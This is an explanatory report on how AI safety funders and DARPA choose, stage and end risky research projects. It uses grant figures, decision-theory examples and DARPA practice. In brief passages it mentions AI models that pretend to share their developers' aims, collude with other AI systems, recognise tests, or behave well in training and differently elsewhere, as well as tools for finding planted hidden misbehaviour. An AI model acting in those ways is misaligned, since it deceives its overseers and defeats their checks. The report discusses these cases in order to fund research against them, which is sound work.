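# How funders choose and stop high-risk research projects, and what this means for AI safety funding

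## What does a funder of AI safety research have to decide?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Alignment research is the part that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers change how models learn, so that a model does the task instead of just producing answers that its graders like. Others analyze the internals of trained networks to find out what they compute, or design safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against its operators.

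AI companies do a good deal of AI safety research themselves. Much of the rest happens in universities and small non-profit organisations that depend on grants, and this funding has grown fast. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In 2026 one foundation, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), expects to commit more than $1 billion. Like every other funder in the field, it must divide its money among projects whose chances of success nobody can estimate well. Government agencies that fund risky research, especially DARPA in the US military, have faced the same difficulty for more than sixty years.

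### Why results are hard to foresee and slow to judge

Alignment researchers have no measure of success that everyone in the field accepts, as battery researchers have in the amount of energy a battery stores. They most want to know how systems more capable than today's will behave in situations nobody has tried. A good score on a test of a current model is weak evidence about that, and weaker still if the model can recognise a test. This makes it harder for grantmakers (the people at a philanthropic funder who investigate and recommend grants) to judge what a grant will achieve. In some other areas of charity they can estimate its effect per dollar, but 80,000 Hours reports that in AI safety they rely more on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the record of similar grants.

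The record takes years to build up. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising post by Manifund, a platform that gives individuals budgets to grant on their own judgement, presents Timaeus as a success. In August 2023 four people put $143,000 into starting Timaeus, a small research group. It later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation that has since received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That success took three years to show. It shows that a much larger funder came to think well of the team, but whether the research will make any AI system safer is still an open question.

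AI safety research also has no customer in the usual sense. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to found new safety organisations, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A start-up with a useless product runs out of buyers, which alerts its investors, but a grant-funded team can keep working on the wrong problem for as long as the funder pays.

AI companies do use some alignment methods. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, now leads AI grantmaking at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in the company. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he grants that AI companies invest heavily in the safety of their own models, but he wants independent institutions to evaluate models as well. So companies will pay for methods that improve their current products. They mostly won't pay for work on systems that don't exist yet,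 or for work that checks up on them, unless they choose to invite it.

Researchers also disagree about which problems matter. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding push safety researchers away from ambitious problems, and praised those who had tried such problems and failed. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety laboratory Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability, the ambitious and well-known attempt to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute, had probably harmed the field. He thought it had absorbed people who could have done something more useful, and that its air of ambition had made the research worse. He did welcome the ambitious work of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical group. These are opinions from a web forum and don't settle the value of interpretability, but they show that two experienced people can look back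 over years of published work and still disagree about whether it was worth funding.

Following other funders or researchers would not help a funder much either. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces 18 research directions through 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. Some joined the mainstream and others faded. Money and researchers' attention seldom moved together, and one often trailed the other by years.

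### Four decisions

A funder of AI safety research has to decide which problems to pay for, which teams to back, how much to give at each stage, and when to stop.

A funder has to decide which problems to fund, and can either draw up its own list or let applicants propose them. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed technical research areas and offered about $40 million for them over five months. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has a very different list, which includes off-switches, speed limits and certification for data centres. Nobody can show that either list is the right one, because funders choose under *deep uncertainty*, where people disagree about the probabilities and even about which outcomes are possible.

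Roulette is uncertain but not deeply so, since every player can work out the odds. The odds are harder to agree on for a question that Manifund's founder put to people in the field, which was how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) includes the question and their comments. One respondent had asked the AI model Claude, which answered 10%, but would personally have guessed higher. Another proposed leaving the number to AI forecasters. Even if everyone trusted one number, people would still disagree about whether a crash would take down the whole economy, whether Chinese developers would also stall, and whether money for safety would matter less by then.

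Funders usually respond by spreading their money across a *portfolio*, meaning all the projects a funder supports at one time, judged together. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes how one of the foundation's teams plans for the case in which AI transforms society within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across earlier and later dates. Whatever the date turns out to be, some of the grants will have been badly timed. Those grants would look like mistakes if judged one at a time, but the foundation made them because it could not be sure of the date.

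A funder has to decide which teams to support, weighing the idea and the people separately, and often has far more applicants than it can fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes a small round run by a new initiative called grantmaking.ai, which drew 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, and 33 projects received an average of about $30,000 each. The harder choice in that round was among the endorsed proposals, because there were nearly three times as many as the budget could cover.

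Funders can choose projects in two broad ways. *Peer review* means choosing projects by the scores of outside experts. For example, an agency with a hundred applications and money for ten might send them all to a panel of professors and fund the ten with the highest total scores. *Discretion* means letting one staff member choose projects without being bound by reviewers' scores. An official at the same agency could then fund the application that came fortieth, because one professor thought it brilliant and the others thought it impossible. Many funders fall somewhere between the two. At Coefficient Giving, for instance, a typical grant needs active approval from just one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

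**How much to give at each stage.** A funder can pay for a whole project at once or begin small and add more later. The Project Tailwind call offers three levels of funding. The lowest is $200,000–$2 million for a new idea, the middle is $2–20 million, and the highest is $20–200 million or more for an organisation ready to grow. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, gives smaller amounts, from $100 to $200,000. It takes five days on average to decide on its Rapid Grants, which go up to $20,000.

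Small first payments limit the loss if a project fails, but a funder that makes them can also lose the team. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory to found an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thought a slower funder would probably have missed the chance to fund them.

A funder that pays in stages must decide whether each new stage should begin. It usually does this with a *milestone*, a result agreed in advance that a project must reach by a set date. Suppose a team wants three years of money for a tool that detects hidden misbehaviour in language models. The team and funder agree that after twelve months the tool must find the fault in eight out of ten models in which other researchers have planted one. If the second year's money depends on the result, this is a go/no-go milestone.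 Milestones like this are awkward in alignment research because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises on its own, so the team could pass the test without getting much closer to what the funder wants.

**When to stop.** A *kill decision* is a decision to end a project, not renew it, or not start its next phase for reasons of merit. If the tool finds three out of ten faults and the funder therefore withholds the second year's money, that is a kill decision. Many projects lose funding for other reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small AI safety grants since 2017, closed in August 2026, and its outgoing managers attributed this partly to institutional friction over certain kinds of grant. A researcher who had counted on a renewal there lost a source of money, but not because anyone had judged the research to be poor.

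Philanthropic grants commonly run for a fixed term, so a foundation usually stops a project by not renewing its grant. Often there is no milestone it can cite as a reason. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours several stories of trying to tell a grantee that the work was going badly, then finding the grantee shocked when the money ended. The decision is easy to put off because people may lose their jobs and the person making it has often backed the project from the start.

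### Who pays, and how much

The table lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety work. It uses funders' own published figures where they exist, and the rest come from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M (estimate) | Manifund; covers more than AI safety research |
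| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M (estimate) | Manifund, from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M (estimate) | up to $100M | Own statement; includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | about $100M | Own job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Own statement; includes other causes |
| Lightcone Commons | none | about $45M | Own statement; first round only |
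| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (estimate) | Manifund |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M (estimate) | Own total of $7.05M to 1 November, extended to the full year |

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Manifund has a higher figure for 2025, $409 million, which it reached by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds. That total counts different things from the foundation's own figures, and the public lists leave out some large grants and change as the foundation adds grants or moves them between years. The foundation's figures are the better guide to growth because they use one definition for all three years. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving to all causes in 2025 at over $1 billion, so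 AI safety took about a third.

Several of the other rows overstate what goes to research. The OpenAI Foundation's figure, which Zaremba gave in June 2026, is more than $130 million in grants that it was then finalising for "AI resilience", which covers pandemic prevention, cyber-security and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports other causes, though an outside tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, put the AI share of its 2025 grants at 86%. The table omits public money. DARPA and the US National Science Foundation run a joint program on interpretability and control with awards of about $1.5 million, and in Britain the research agency ARIA and the AI Security Institute also fund work in the area.

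The field is also less varied than the number of rows suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, with Tallinn paying the rest, and both men are funding Lightcone Commons. Each organisation has different people evaluating proposals, so a rejected team can still get a second opinion, though it will often be asking for the same donors' money.

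Much larger sums may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that new AI fortunes will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, and Anthropic did so in November 2026. But Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz already hold much of their wealth in AI, in which case an AI crash would shrink several of the budgets in the table at once.

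The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, names staff time as the main constraint on its work; money does not currently limit it. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, expects a new AI grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Any method of choosing or stopping projects that takes many hours per grant therefore leaves the grantmaker less time to make other grants.

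## What does theory say about spreading money and stopping projects?

If a funder can put numbers on its projects' chances of success, economists have worked out how it should spread its money, which project it should try first and when it should stop one. AI safety funders can only guess at those numbers, but the calculations are still useful to them because some answers barely change with the guesses, and others depend on a single guess that a grantmaker can investigate.

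### Projects that share an assumption

Suppose a funder backs five research agendas, and each has a 10% chance of producing a method that works. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

where p is the chance for each agenda and n is the number of agendas.

Now suppose that all five need the same thing to be true, say that a model's goals show up in its internal activity in a form researchers can read. This assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda succeeds with probability 20%, and if it is false they all fail. Taken alone, each agenda still has a 10% chance. But with q as the probability of the assumption, the chance of at least one success is now

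q × [1 − (1 − p/q)ⁿ] = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 34%

The loss is modest because the assumption had a 50% chance of being true. If it had a 20% chance and each agenda then succeeded half the time, the chance of at least one success would be 19%. If it had a 10% chance and success then became certain, the chance would be 10%, so five agendas would be no better than one. The expected number of successes is one half in every case, so a grantmaker who rates proposals one at a time would see no difference between these portfolios.

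The shared assumption also changes which grant the funder should make next. A sixth agenda of the same kind would raise the 34% by about 3.3 percentage points. An agenda that did not need the assumption would raise it by about as much with only a 5% chance of success, so a grantmaker could reasonably choose it even though it looks half as promising.

Shared weaknesses matter even more for safeguards that run side by side. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if the safeguards always fail in the same conditions.

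They then judged seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies train models today. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they like. The second is a variant in which another AI model does the rating. The third is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Five of the seven conditions defeat all three techniques, and a sixth, collusion between AI systems, defeats the two that use an AI as supervisor. A funder that paid for improvements to all three would therefore spread its risk very little.

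Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument, without experiments, and call the analysis exploratory. Their text also contradicts their table in several places about which conditions make which technique fail. Still, it is easier for a grantmaker to work out which current grants would all fail if a given claim turned out to be false than to estimate how likely each grant is to succeed.

### Paying for a pilot

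A project costs 10, succeeds with probability 10% and pays 80 if it does. Its expected net value is 0.1 × 80 − 10 = −2, so a funder that had to decide once and for all should refuse it.

Suppose instead that the first 1 of the 10 pays for a pilot, and the funder can stop afterwards. The pilot passes 80% of the projects that would eventually succeed and 20% of those that would fail. The value is then

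−(pilot cost) + P(pass) × [P(success given a pass) × payoff − remaining cost]

The project passes with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. A project that passes succeeds with probability 8/26, or about 31%. So the value is −1 + 0.26 × (0.31 × 80 − 9), or about +3.1. The research is the same as before, so the whole gain comes from the right to stop.

A pilot that passes half of the future successes and half of the future failures gives no information. After a pass, the chance of success is still 10%, so the funder would be paying 9 more for an expected 8. Its best choice is not to start, just as it would be without the pilot. If the payoff were 120, the project would be worth 2 without a pilot, and still worth 2 with an uninformative one as long as the funder ignored the result.

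Weak milestones do nearly as badly. If the test is too easy, as a test on planted faults might be, and 60% of future failures pass along with 80% of future successes, the value drops to about −0.2.

Even an informative pilot is useless if its result can't change the decision. If the payoff were 500 instead of 80, with the original pilot, a project that failed the pilot would still have a 2.7% chance of success. That chance would be worth 13.5, more than the remaining cost of 9, so the funder should carry on anyway. The same is true for any payoff above 333. A funder who believes that a grant might help avert a catastrophe can use this reasoning to justify never stopping a project. The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the payoff estimate, which the funder's enthusiasm tends to inflate.

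The general theory of staged projects comes from Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*. They studied a project with many small stages that a funder can leave at any point, and which pays only if it is finished. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the current estimate of the final benefit and σ the uncertainty (the standard deviation) of that estimate. The funder should continue as long as

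C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases in which it is at least μ. With a remaining cost of 10 and an uncertainty of 10, the funder should go on until the expected benefit falls to about 3. If the uncertainty is more than 1.25 times the remaining cost, it can be right to continue with an expected benefit below zero, because the funder will probably stop before it has to accept a bad result.

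Money already spent does not appear in the rule, but the order of the work matters. Roberts and Weitzman show that a funder who can choose the order should begin with the stages that remove the most uncertainty per dollar. If the pilot in the example came after the funder had spent 9 of the 10, the funder would finish the project even if the pilot failed, because the remaining chance of success would be worth 2.2 and finishing would cost only 1. The project's value at the start would then be back to −2.

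The formula depends on information arriving steadily, with uncertainty shrinking in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman say it doesn't cover research in which a breakthrough can come suddenly. Some alignment research, especially theoretical work, may be like that, and an early milestone there would mostly measure whether the team had been working.

### Which project to try first

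Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a row of closed boxes. The searcher pays to open a box and learn what reward it holds, can stop at any time, and keeps only the best reward found. Weitzman proved that one number for each box is enough to settle the order. It is the value z that solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the box and X is its uncertain reward. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the reward beats z, counting zero when it doesn't. The searcher opens the box with the highest z, and stops when the best reward so far is higher than the z of every box still closed.

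A long shot and a safe project each cost 1. The long shot pays 10 with probability 0.2, so 0.2 × (10 − z) = 1 and z is 5. The safe project pays 4 with probability 0.9, so 0.9 × (4 − z) = 1 and z is about 2.9. The funder should try the long shot first because its z is higher, even though its average payoff is 2 and the safe project's is 3.6.

Calculating the expected return for each order confirms this. A funder that starts with the long shot pays for the safe project only if the long shot fails, so its expected net return is −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (3.6 − 1) = 3.08. A funder that starts with the safe project should still try the long shot even if the safe project returns 4, because 4 is less than 5. It therefore always pays for both, and its expected net return is 2.88. The difference of 0.2 is the cost of the safe project multiplied by the one-in-five chance that the long shot succeeds and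 makes the safe project unnecessary.

Weitzman's example is a company looking for a cheaper way to make a product. Process alpha costs less to research, takes less time, has a higher average saving and can't fail completely, while process omega saves nothing four times out of five. The company should still research omega first, because the expected value of starting with omega is 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If it could afford to research only one, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 alone compared with omega's 19.7. The advice to begin with long shots therefore applies to funders who will be able to pay for the safe project afterwards.

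It is also for funders who can wait. If a result loses value while the funder waits for it, the equation becomes

c = β × E[max(X − z, 0)] − (1 − β) × z

where β is the share of the value that remains after the time one project takes. Say that each project takes a year. If a year's wait costs a tenth of the value, the long shot has a z of about 2.9 and the safe project 2.5, so the order stands. If it costs a fifth, they have 1.7 and 2.0, and the safe project should go first. Weitzman remarks that the discount can also stand for the chance of an accident that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. A funder who sees a one in five chance each year that safety research will come too late has a reason to prefer the safe project, even if the long shot is the more exciting of the two.

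A funder in a hurry could also fund both projects at once. Doing so is worth 2.88 in the original example, only 0.2 less than the best sequence. Weitzman left parallel work out of his model, along with deadlines, correlated rewards and the option of abandoning a project halfway. He thought the rule would still work as a rough guide in those cases.

### When a few projects produce most of the value

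A project's z depends only on the upper end of its possible rewards. When the funder should try the long shot doesn't depend on whether its failures are worth 0 or 3, but a small chance of a much larger success means the funder should try it earlier. This matters most when payoffs are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large successes make up most of the total.

Suppose 100 grants cost 1 each. Ninety produce nothing, nine produce 5 each, and one produces 500, which is 92% of the total of 545. If payoffs look like this, it makes sense to accept that most grants will fail, because a few large successes can justify the whole portfolio. This approach is called hits-based giving.

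They also make a funder's record hard to interpret. Someone who makes 20 grants of this kind has an 18% chance of making at least one that returns 500. Without one, the 20 grants return a total of about 9 on average, less than half their cost. So about four times out of five, a funder with excellent judgement would seem to have wasted the money.

Stopping projects early also becomes a harder choice. If the funder runs the earlier pilot on all 100 grants, at a tenth of the cost of each, total spending falls from 100 to about 33. Expected value falls from 545 to 436, because the pilot wrongly ends a fifth of the successes. The funder therefore saves about 67 in spending and loses 109 in expected value. If it can find more projects as good as these, the saved money will buy far more than 109 of value. If it has run out of good projects, or of staff to look for them, it should let all 100 run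 to the end. Coefficient Giving's shortage of staff time weakens the case for strict milestones there.

Alignment research may well have payoffs like these, but this would be hard to check because researchers still disagree about the value of work published years ago.

### When one success is not enough

Weitzman's searcher keeps only the best reward. That suits a company that needs only one of two manufacturing processes. The processes are *substitutes*, because once one works, the other is worth little. Safety research may need several results at once. For example, a method for detecting deception is of limited use without a method for removing it. Economists call such projects *complements*, because each is worth more if the other exists.

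Weitzman's index can mislead a funder when the long shot and the safe project are complements. Suppose they still cost 1 each and succeed with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, but pay 10 only if both succeed. Each is worthless alone, so the index is negative for both, and a funder who followed it would fund neither. Yet funding the long shot first, and the safe project only if the long shot succeeds, is worth −1 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 10 − 1) = +0.6. Reversing the order is worth −0.1, and funding both at once is worth −0.2.

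With complements, the long shot again goes first, but because its failure, rather than its success, lets the funder stop. If the long shot fails, the funder has to cancel a project that has a 90% chance of doing what its team promised. A review of that team's own milestones would not reveal a reason to cancel.

Some alignment techniques seem to complement each other. Dung and Mai examine debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and edits the activity inside a network that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. In their table, debate fails under five of the seven conditions and representation engineering under two. Both fail under only one, in which a model learns to behave well in training and then behaves differently elsewhere. Together they would cover the other six conditions if both can work in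 the same system, which nobody had yet shown.

Shared assumptions can help when agendas are complements. If two agendas must both succeed and each has a 10% chance, the chance that both do is 1% if they are independent and 2% if both need the even-odds assumption from the earlier example. A funder therefore has to decide whether it needs one success or several before it can decide how far to spread its money.

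### Why the best-looking proposal disappoints

All these calculations assume the funder's estimates are accurate. Suppose 100 proposals are equally good, and reviewers score them without bias but with random error. A funder who picks the proposal with the highest score will overestimate it by about 2.5 standard deviations of that error on average, because it is the proposal with the largest upward error. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*.

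James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect in a 2006 paper. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures, in which the highest-scoring of three equally good options is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations and the highest-scoring of ten by 1.54. Ben-Haim also proves that the average overestimate can't be negative. The chosen option scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. So it must be overrated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose average error is zero.

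The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, but by less than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a column of figures that a simulation error had made too small. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. The decision maker picks the best of the three 73% of the time.

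The usual remedy is to shrink each score towards the average:

estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (score − m)

Here m is the average true value of the proposals, τ is the spread of their true values and σ is the size of the scoring error. If all the proposals are equally good, τ is zero and every estimate becomes m, which is correct. If τ and σ are equal, the funder should halve each score's distance from the average. The highest-scoring of 100 proposals would then score about 3.5σ above the average, and the funder should expect its true value to be about 1.8σ above the average.

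When every score has the same error, shrinking doesn't change the ranking, only how many proposals clear the funder's bar. It can change the ranking when some estimates are rougher than others. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* uses a toy charity evaluator to show how a poorly understood option can rank above a better one because its estimate is rougher. If m is 0 and τ is 1, a proposal that scores 2 after a careful investigation, with an error of 0.5, shrinks to 1.6, while one that scores 3 after a quick phone call, with an error of 2, shrinks to 0.6.

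Projects that a funder chose for their high scores will, on average, turn out worse than those scores, even when the teams do everything right. The funder will therefore stop too many projects if it compares their first results with the original scores instead of the shrunken estimates.

Ben-Haim objects to the remedy because the decision maker isn't given m and τ. Statisticians can partly answer this by estimating them from the scores. For example, if proposals' scores have a variance of 2, and the differences between repeat scores of the same proposal imply an error variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls this solution from a paper of his own, along with a second, which is to simulate the whole selection process and measure how much it overrates the winner.

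That works only for errors that differ from one reviewer or proposal to the next. If everyone on the panel overrates interpretability, repeated scoring won't reveal it. Shared errors do reduce the curse, since the best interpretability proposal is then no more overrated than the others, but the panel will still overrate all of them.

The formula also assumes that true values follow a bell curve, so it can fail badly when the distribution has heavy tails, with a few projects worth far more than the rest. Suppose that 99% of proposals are worth nothing, 1% are worth 10, and the scoring error is 2. If a proposal scores 8, the formula estimates its value at 1.7, but the correct estimate is 9.5 because a worthless proposal would almost never score so high. If a proposal scores 4, the formula gives 0.9, while the correct estimate is close to zero. A funder that expects a few enormous successes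 should therefore trust exceptional scores more than the standard correction does, and middling scores much less. It needs an independent reason to expect those successes, though, because a funder that merely hoped for them could defend the same policy.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, the people involved can't agree on numbers like q and τ, but some methods don't require them to. In this example with invented payoffs, a funder must choose among three portfolios without knowing whether today's alignment methods will still work on much stronger models.

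| Portfolio | Today's methods carry over | They don't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on today's methods | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| All on new foundations | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Half and half | 7 | 5 | 3 |

A funder that maximises expected value has to estimate the probability that today's methods will carry over. It should put all its money on those methods if the probability is above 57%, put it all on new foundations if the probability is below 37.5%, and split the money if it is in between. The *regret* of a choice is the gap between what it yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the even split, whatever the probability.

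Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, worked out the rule for dividing people between an established treatment of known value W and a new one whose value lies somewhere between L and U. If a share s gets the new treatment, the regret is (1 − s) × (U − W) when the new one turns out as good as possible, and s × (W − L) when it turns out as bad as possible. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

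s = (U − W) / (U − L)

His example is a school district whose pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school. The district knows only that the average under a new program will be between 0 and 4, so it should enrol (4 − 2.7) / 4 = 32.5% of pupils in the program. As the pupils move through school, the range of possible averages narrows, and in his illustration the share enrolled from later cohorts rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%.

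Manski's (2025) *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* still centres on minimax regret. This rule doesn't require a research funder to estimate probabilities, but the funder must specify a best case, which is what people disagree about most when payoffs are heavy-tailed. If an established agenda is worth 2 per dollar and a new one is worth between 0 and 10, the rule gives the new agenda 80% of the money. If an optimist persuades the funder that the upper limit is 100, the share rises to 98%. A funder that looked only at the worst case would give the new agenda nothing.

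The school example also differs from alignment research because the district sees results every year and the pupils' results add up, so a half-right decision helps half of the pupils. Manski says that some choices can't be divided this way, and gives carbon emissions as an example because they affect the whole planet wherever they occur. An AI safety funder can divide its grants, but if a badly aligned system causes a global disaster, the good half of the portfolio won't have protected half of the world. Dividing the money improves the chance that at least one method works, and the earlier arithmetic about shared assumptions applies to that chance.

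*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a summary of work by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, explains that when a funder is about equally ignorant of all its options, splitting the money equally among them comes close to giving the best worst-case expected value. Keeping money in the bank counts as one of those options and isn't assumed to be safer than the others. The result weakens once the funder knows much more about some options than about others.

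Analysts have used a method called robust decision making in climate policy to find out how a plan could fail. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's purpose as improving decisions rather than predictions. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model under a very large number of possible futures and look for the conditions that the bad outcomes have in common. Then they revise the plan, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and an agreed response. A funder with the half-and-half portfolio might agree now to move money towards new foundations if a stronger model defeats two of today's methods. People who disagree about how likely that is can still agree on what to do if it happens.

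A safety funder can write down the few conditions under which most of its grants would fail together, and decide in advance which grants it would stop if one of those conditions came about. This is a small version, done by hand, of simulating thousands of futures and counting the failures. Climate analysts can do the full version because they have models that connect a carbon tax to emissions and economic growth, but nobody has a model that connects a grant to the behaviour of future AI systems.

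## How does DARPA choose its programs and end them?

DARPA is the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. The US government created it in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, and by the 2010s it was spending more than $3 billion a year. It has no laboratories, so companies and universities do the research under contract. DARPA has long worked in stages like those in the theory. It pays for small studies before large programs, has rival teams work on the same problem, and can stop any of them early. A *program* is a set of projects with one stated goal, and usually lasts three to five years. A *program manager* designs the program, picks its teams and can end their work.

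### How an idea becomes a program

DARPA hires managers largely for their ideas. Joshua Elliott, a manager there from 2017 to 2023, explains in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that the biggest part of the job interview is a practice pitch for a program. He estimates that nine times out of ten, a new manager ends up running an altered version of the pitch or something else entirely. Ranka, a manager from 2008 to 2013, writes in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* (2019) that approval can take anywhere from a few weeks to years. A slow approval uses up much of a manager's time at DARPA, because the first contract lasts two years and most managers leave after three to five.

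Some managers arrive without a finished idea. Jackel (2019), in *Program Management at DARPA*, describes joining with a background in machine learning and no direct experience of robotics. The agency gave him two robotics programs that were about to end, and he spent six months watching field tests and asking questions. He then proposed three programs of his own, mostly to apply machine learning to the problems holding robots back.

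Before pitching a program, a manager often funds a *seedling*, a quick study that Ranka says should move an idea "from disbelief to doubt". It serves the same purpose as the pilot in the earlier calculations. By the end, the manager needs at least one plausible technical route to the goal, because without one they can't estimate the cost or ask companies to bid. The program stays open to other routes.

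The manager must also answer eight questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wrote for judging proposals. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists them, and in paraphrase they are:

1. What is the goal, in words that an outsider would understand?
2. How do people do this now, and what limits them?
3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would care if it succeeded, and what would change for them?
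5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it is working?

The last question is the most useful for stopping a program, because the manager has to name the tests before there are teams to protect. Ranka thinks a program that can't answer all eight isn't ready to start. He doesn't think good answers predict success, and says he knows of no way to predict it, but the questions do expose proposals that nobody has thought through. DARPA still asks them of every new program, according to its *Structured for innovation*.

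Windham (2019) explains in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* that a new program needs approval at only two levels. The program manager has to persuade the director of one of the agency's technical offices, and then the agency's director. When Jackel was a program manager, his office directors coached him before he made his case to Tony Tether, then DARPA's director, who made the final decisions.

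Program ideas do not always come from managers. Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, studied the origins of nine programs. The idea for the stealth aircraft program came in 1974 from Chuck Myers, an official elsewhere in the Defense Department, who mentioned it to the deputy director of a DARPA office. The office assigned Ken Perko, a manager it had recently recruited, to approach aircraft companies. At other times a director has chosen a subject and then recruited someone to run the program, or Congress has pushed for a subject. The director had unusually strong influence between 2001 and 2008, under Tether. DARPA's reputation for giving managers freedom therefore describes how they run programs better than how the agency picks subjects.

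### Choosing the teams

Once the director approves a program, the manager publishes an open call that sets out the goals, the measures of success and the rules for bidding. Ranka allows a month for writing the call, 45 to 60 days for proposals, two months for judging them and three for signing contracts. He puts the total at about six months, although these steps add up to nearly eight, and either is fast for a government agency.

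Jackel usually received five to ten times as many proposals as he could fund. He had perhaps a hundred to read, and it pained him to see how much work had gone into the ones he would reject. Managers later began asking for short papers first and encouraging only the stronger applicants to write full proposals.

Unlike the US National Science Foundation, DARPA doesn't use peer review. Jackel picked a handful of government employees, led them through the proposals and produced a ranked list. The director then told him how many of the top proposals DARPA would fund. In Elliott's time, managers chose teams within a budget their superiors had already approved, and the office's leaders signed off on the choice.

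Windham gives two reasons for paying several teams in one program. The teams may be trying rival approaches to the same problem, so that DARPA can see which works, or each may be building a different part of one system. A program with three rival approaches can continue if one team fails. But Elliott's program on AI that could coach small groups of people relied on a single team to build the test environment and run all the evaluations. If that team had failed, Elliott would have had to replace it before he could judge the other teams' work.

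### Who can stop what

The manager and the office director judge the teams continuously, and DARPA has no separate evaluation office. Managers visit teams and call meetings of the whole program. Elliott's meetings brought together as many as 200 people every six months. Jackel set milestones that teams had to meet for the program to continue. If a project fails to produce results, DARPA can stop it and move the money to something more promising.

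Only a program manager's superiors can end a whole program against the manager's wishes. They review each program about once a year. Ranka compares the office director and agency director to a company's board, and says they don't hesitate to end a program that misses its targets. Most of these directors have been program managers themselves. They can also decline to renew a manager's contract after two years. When a manager leaves, the successor decides whether to continue the remaining programs.

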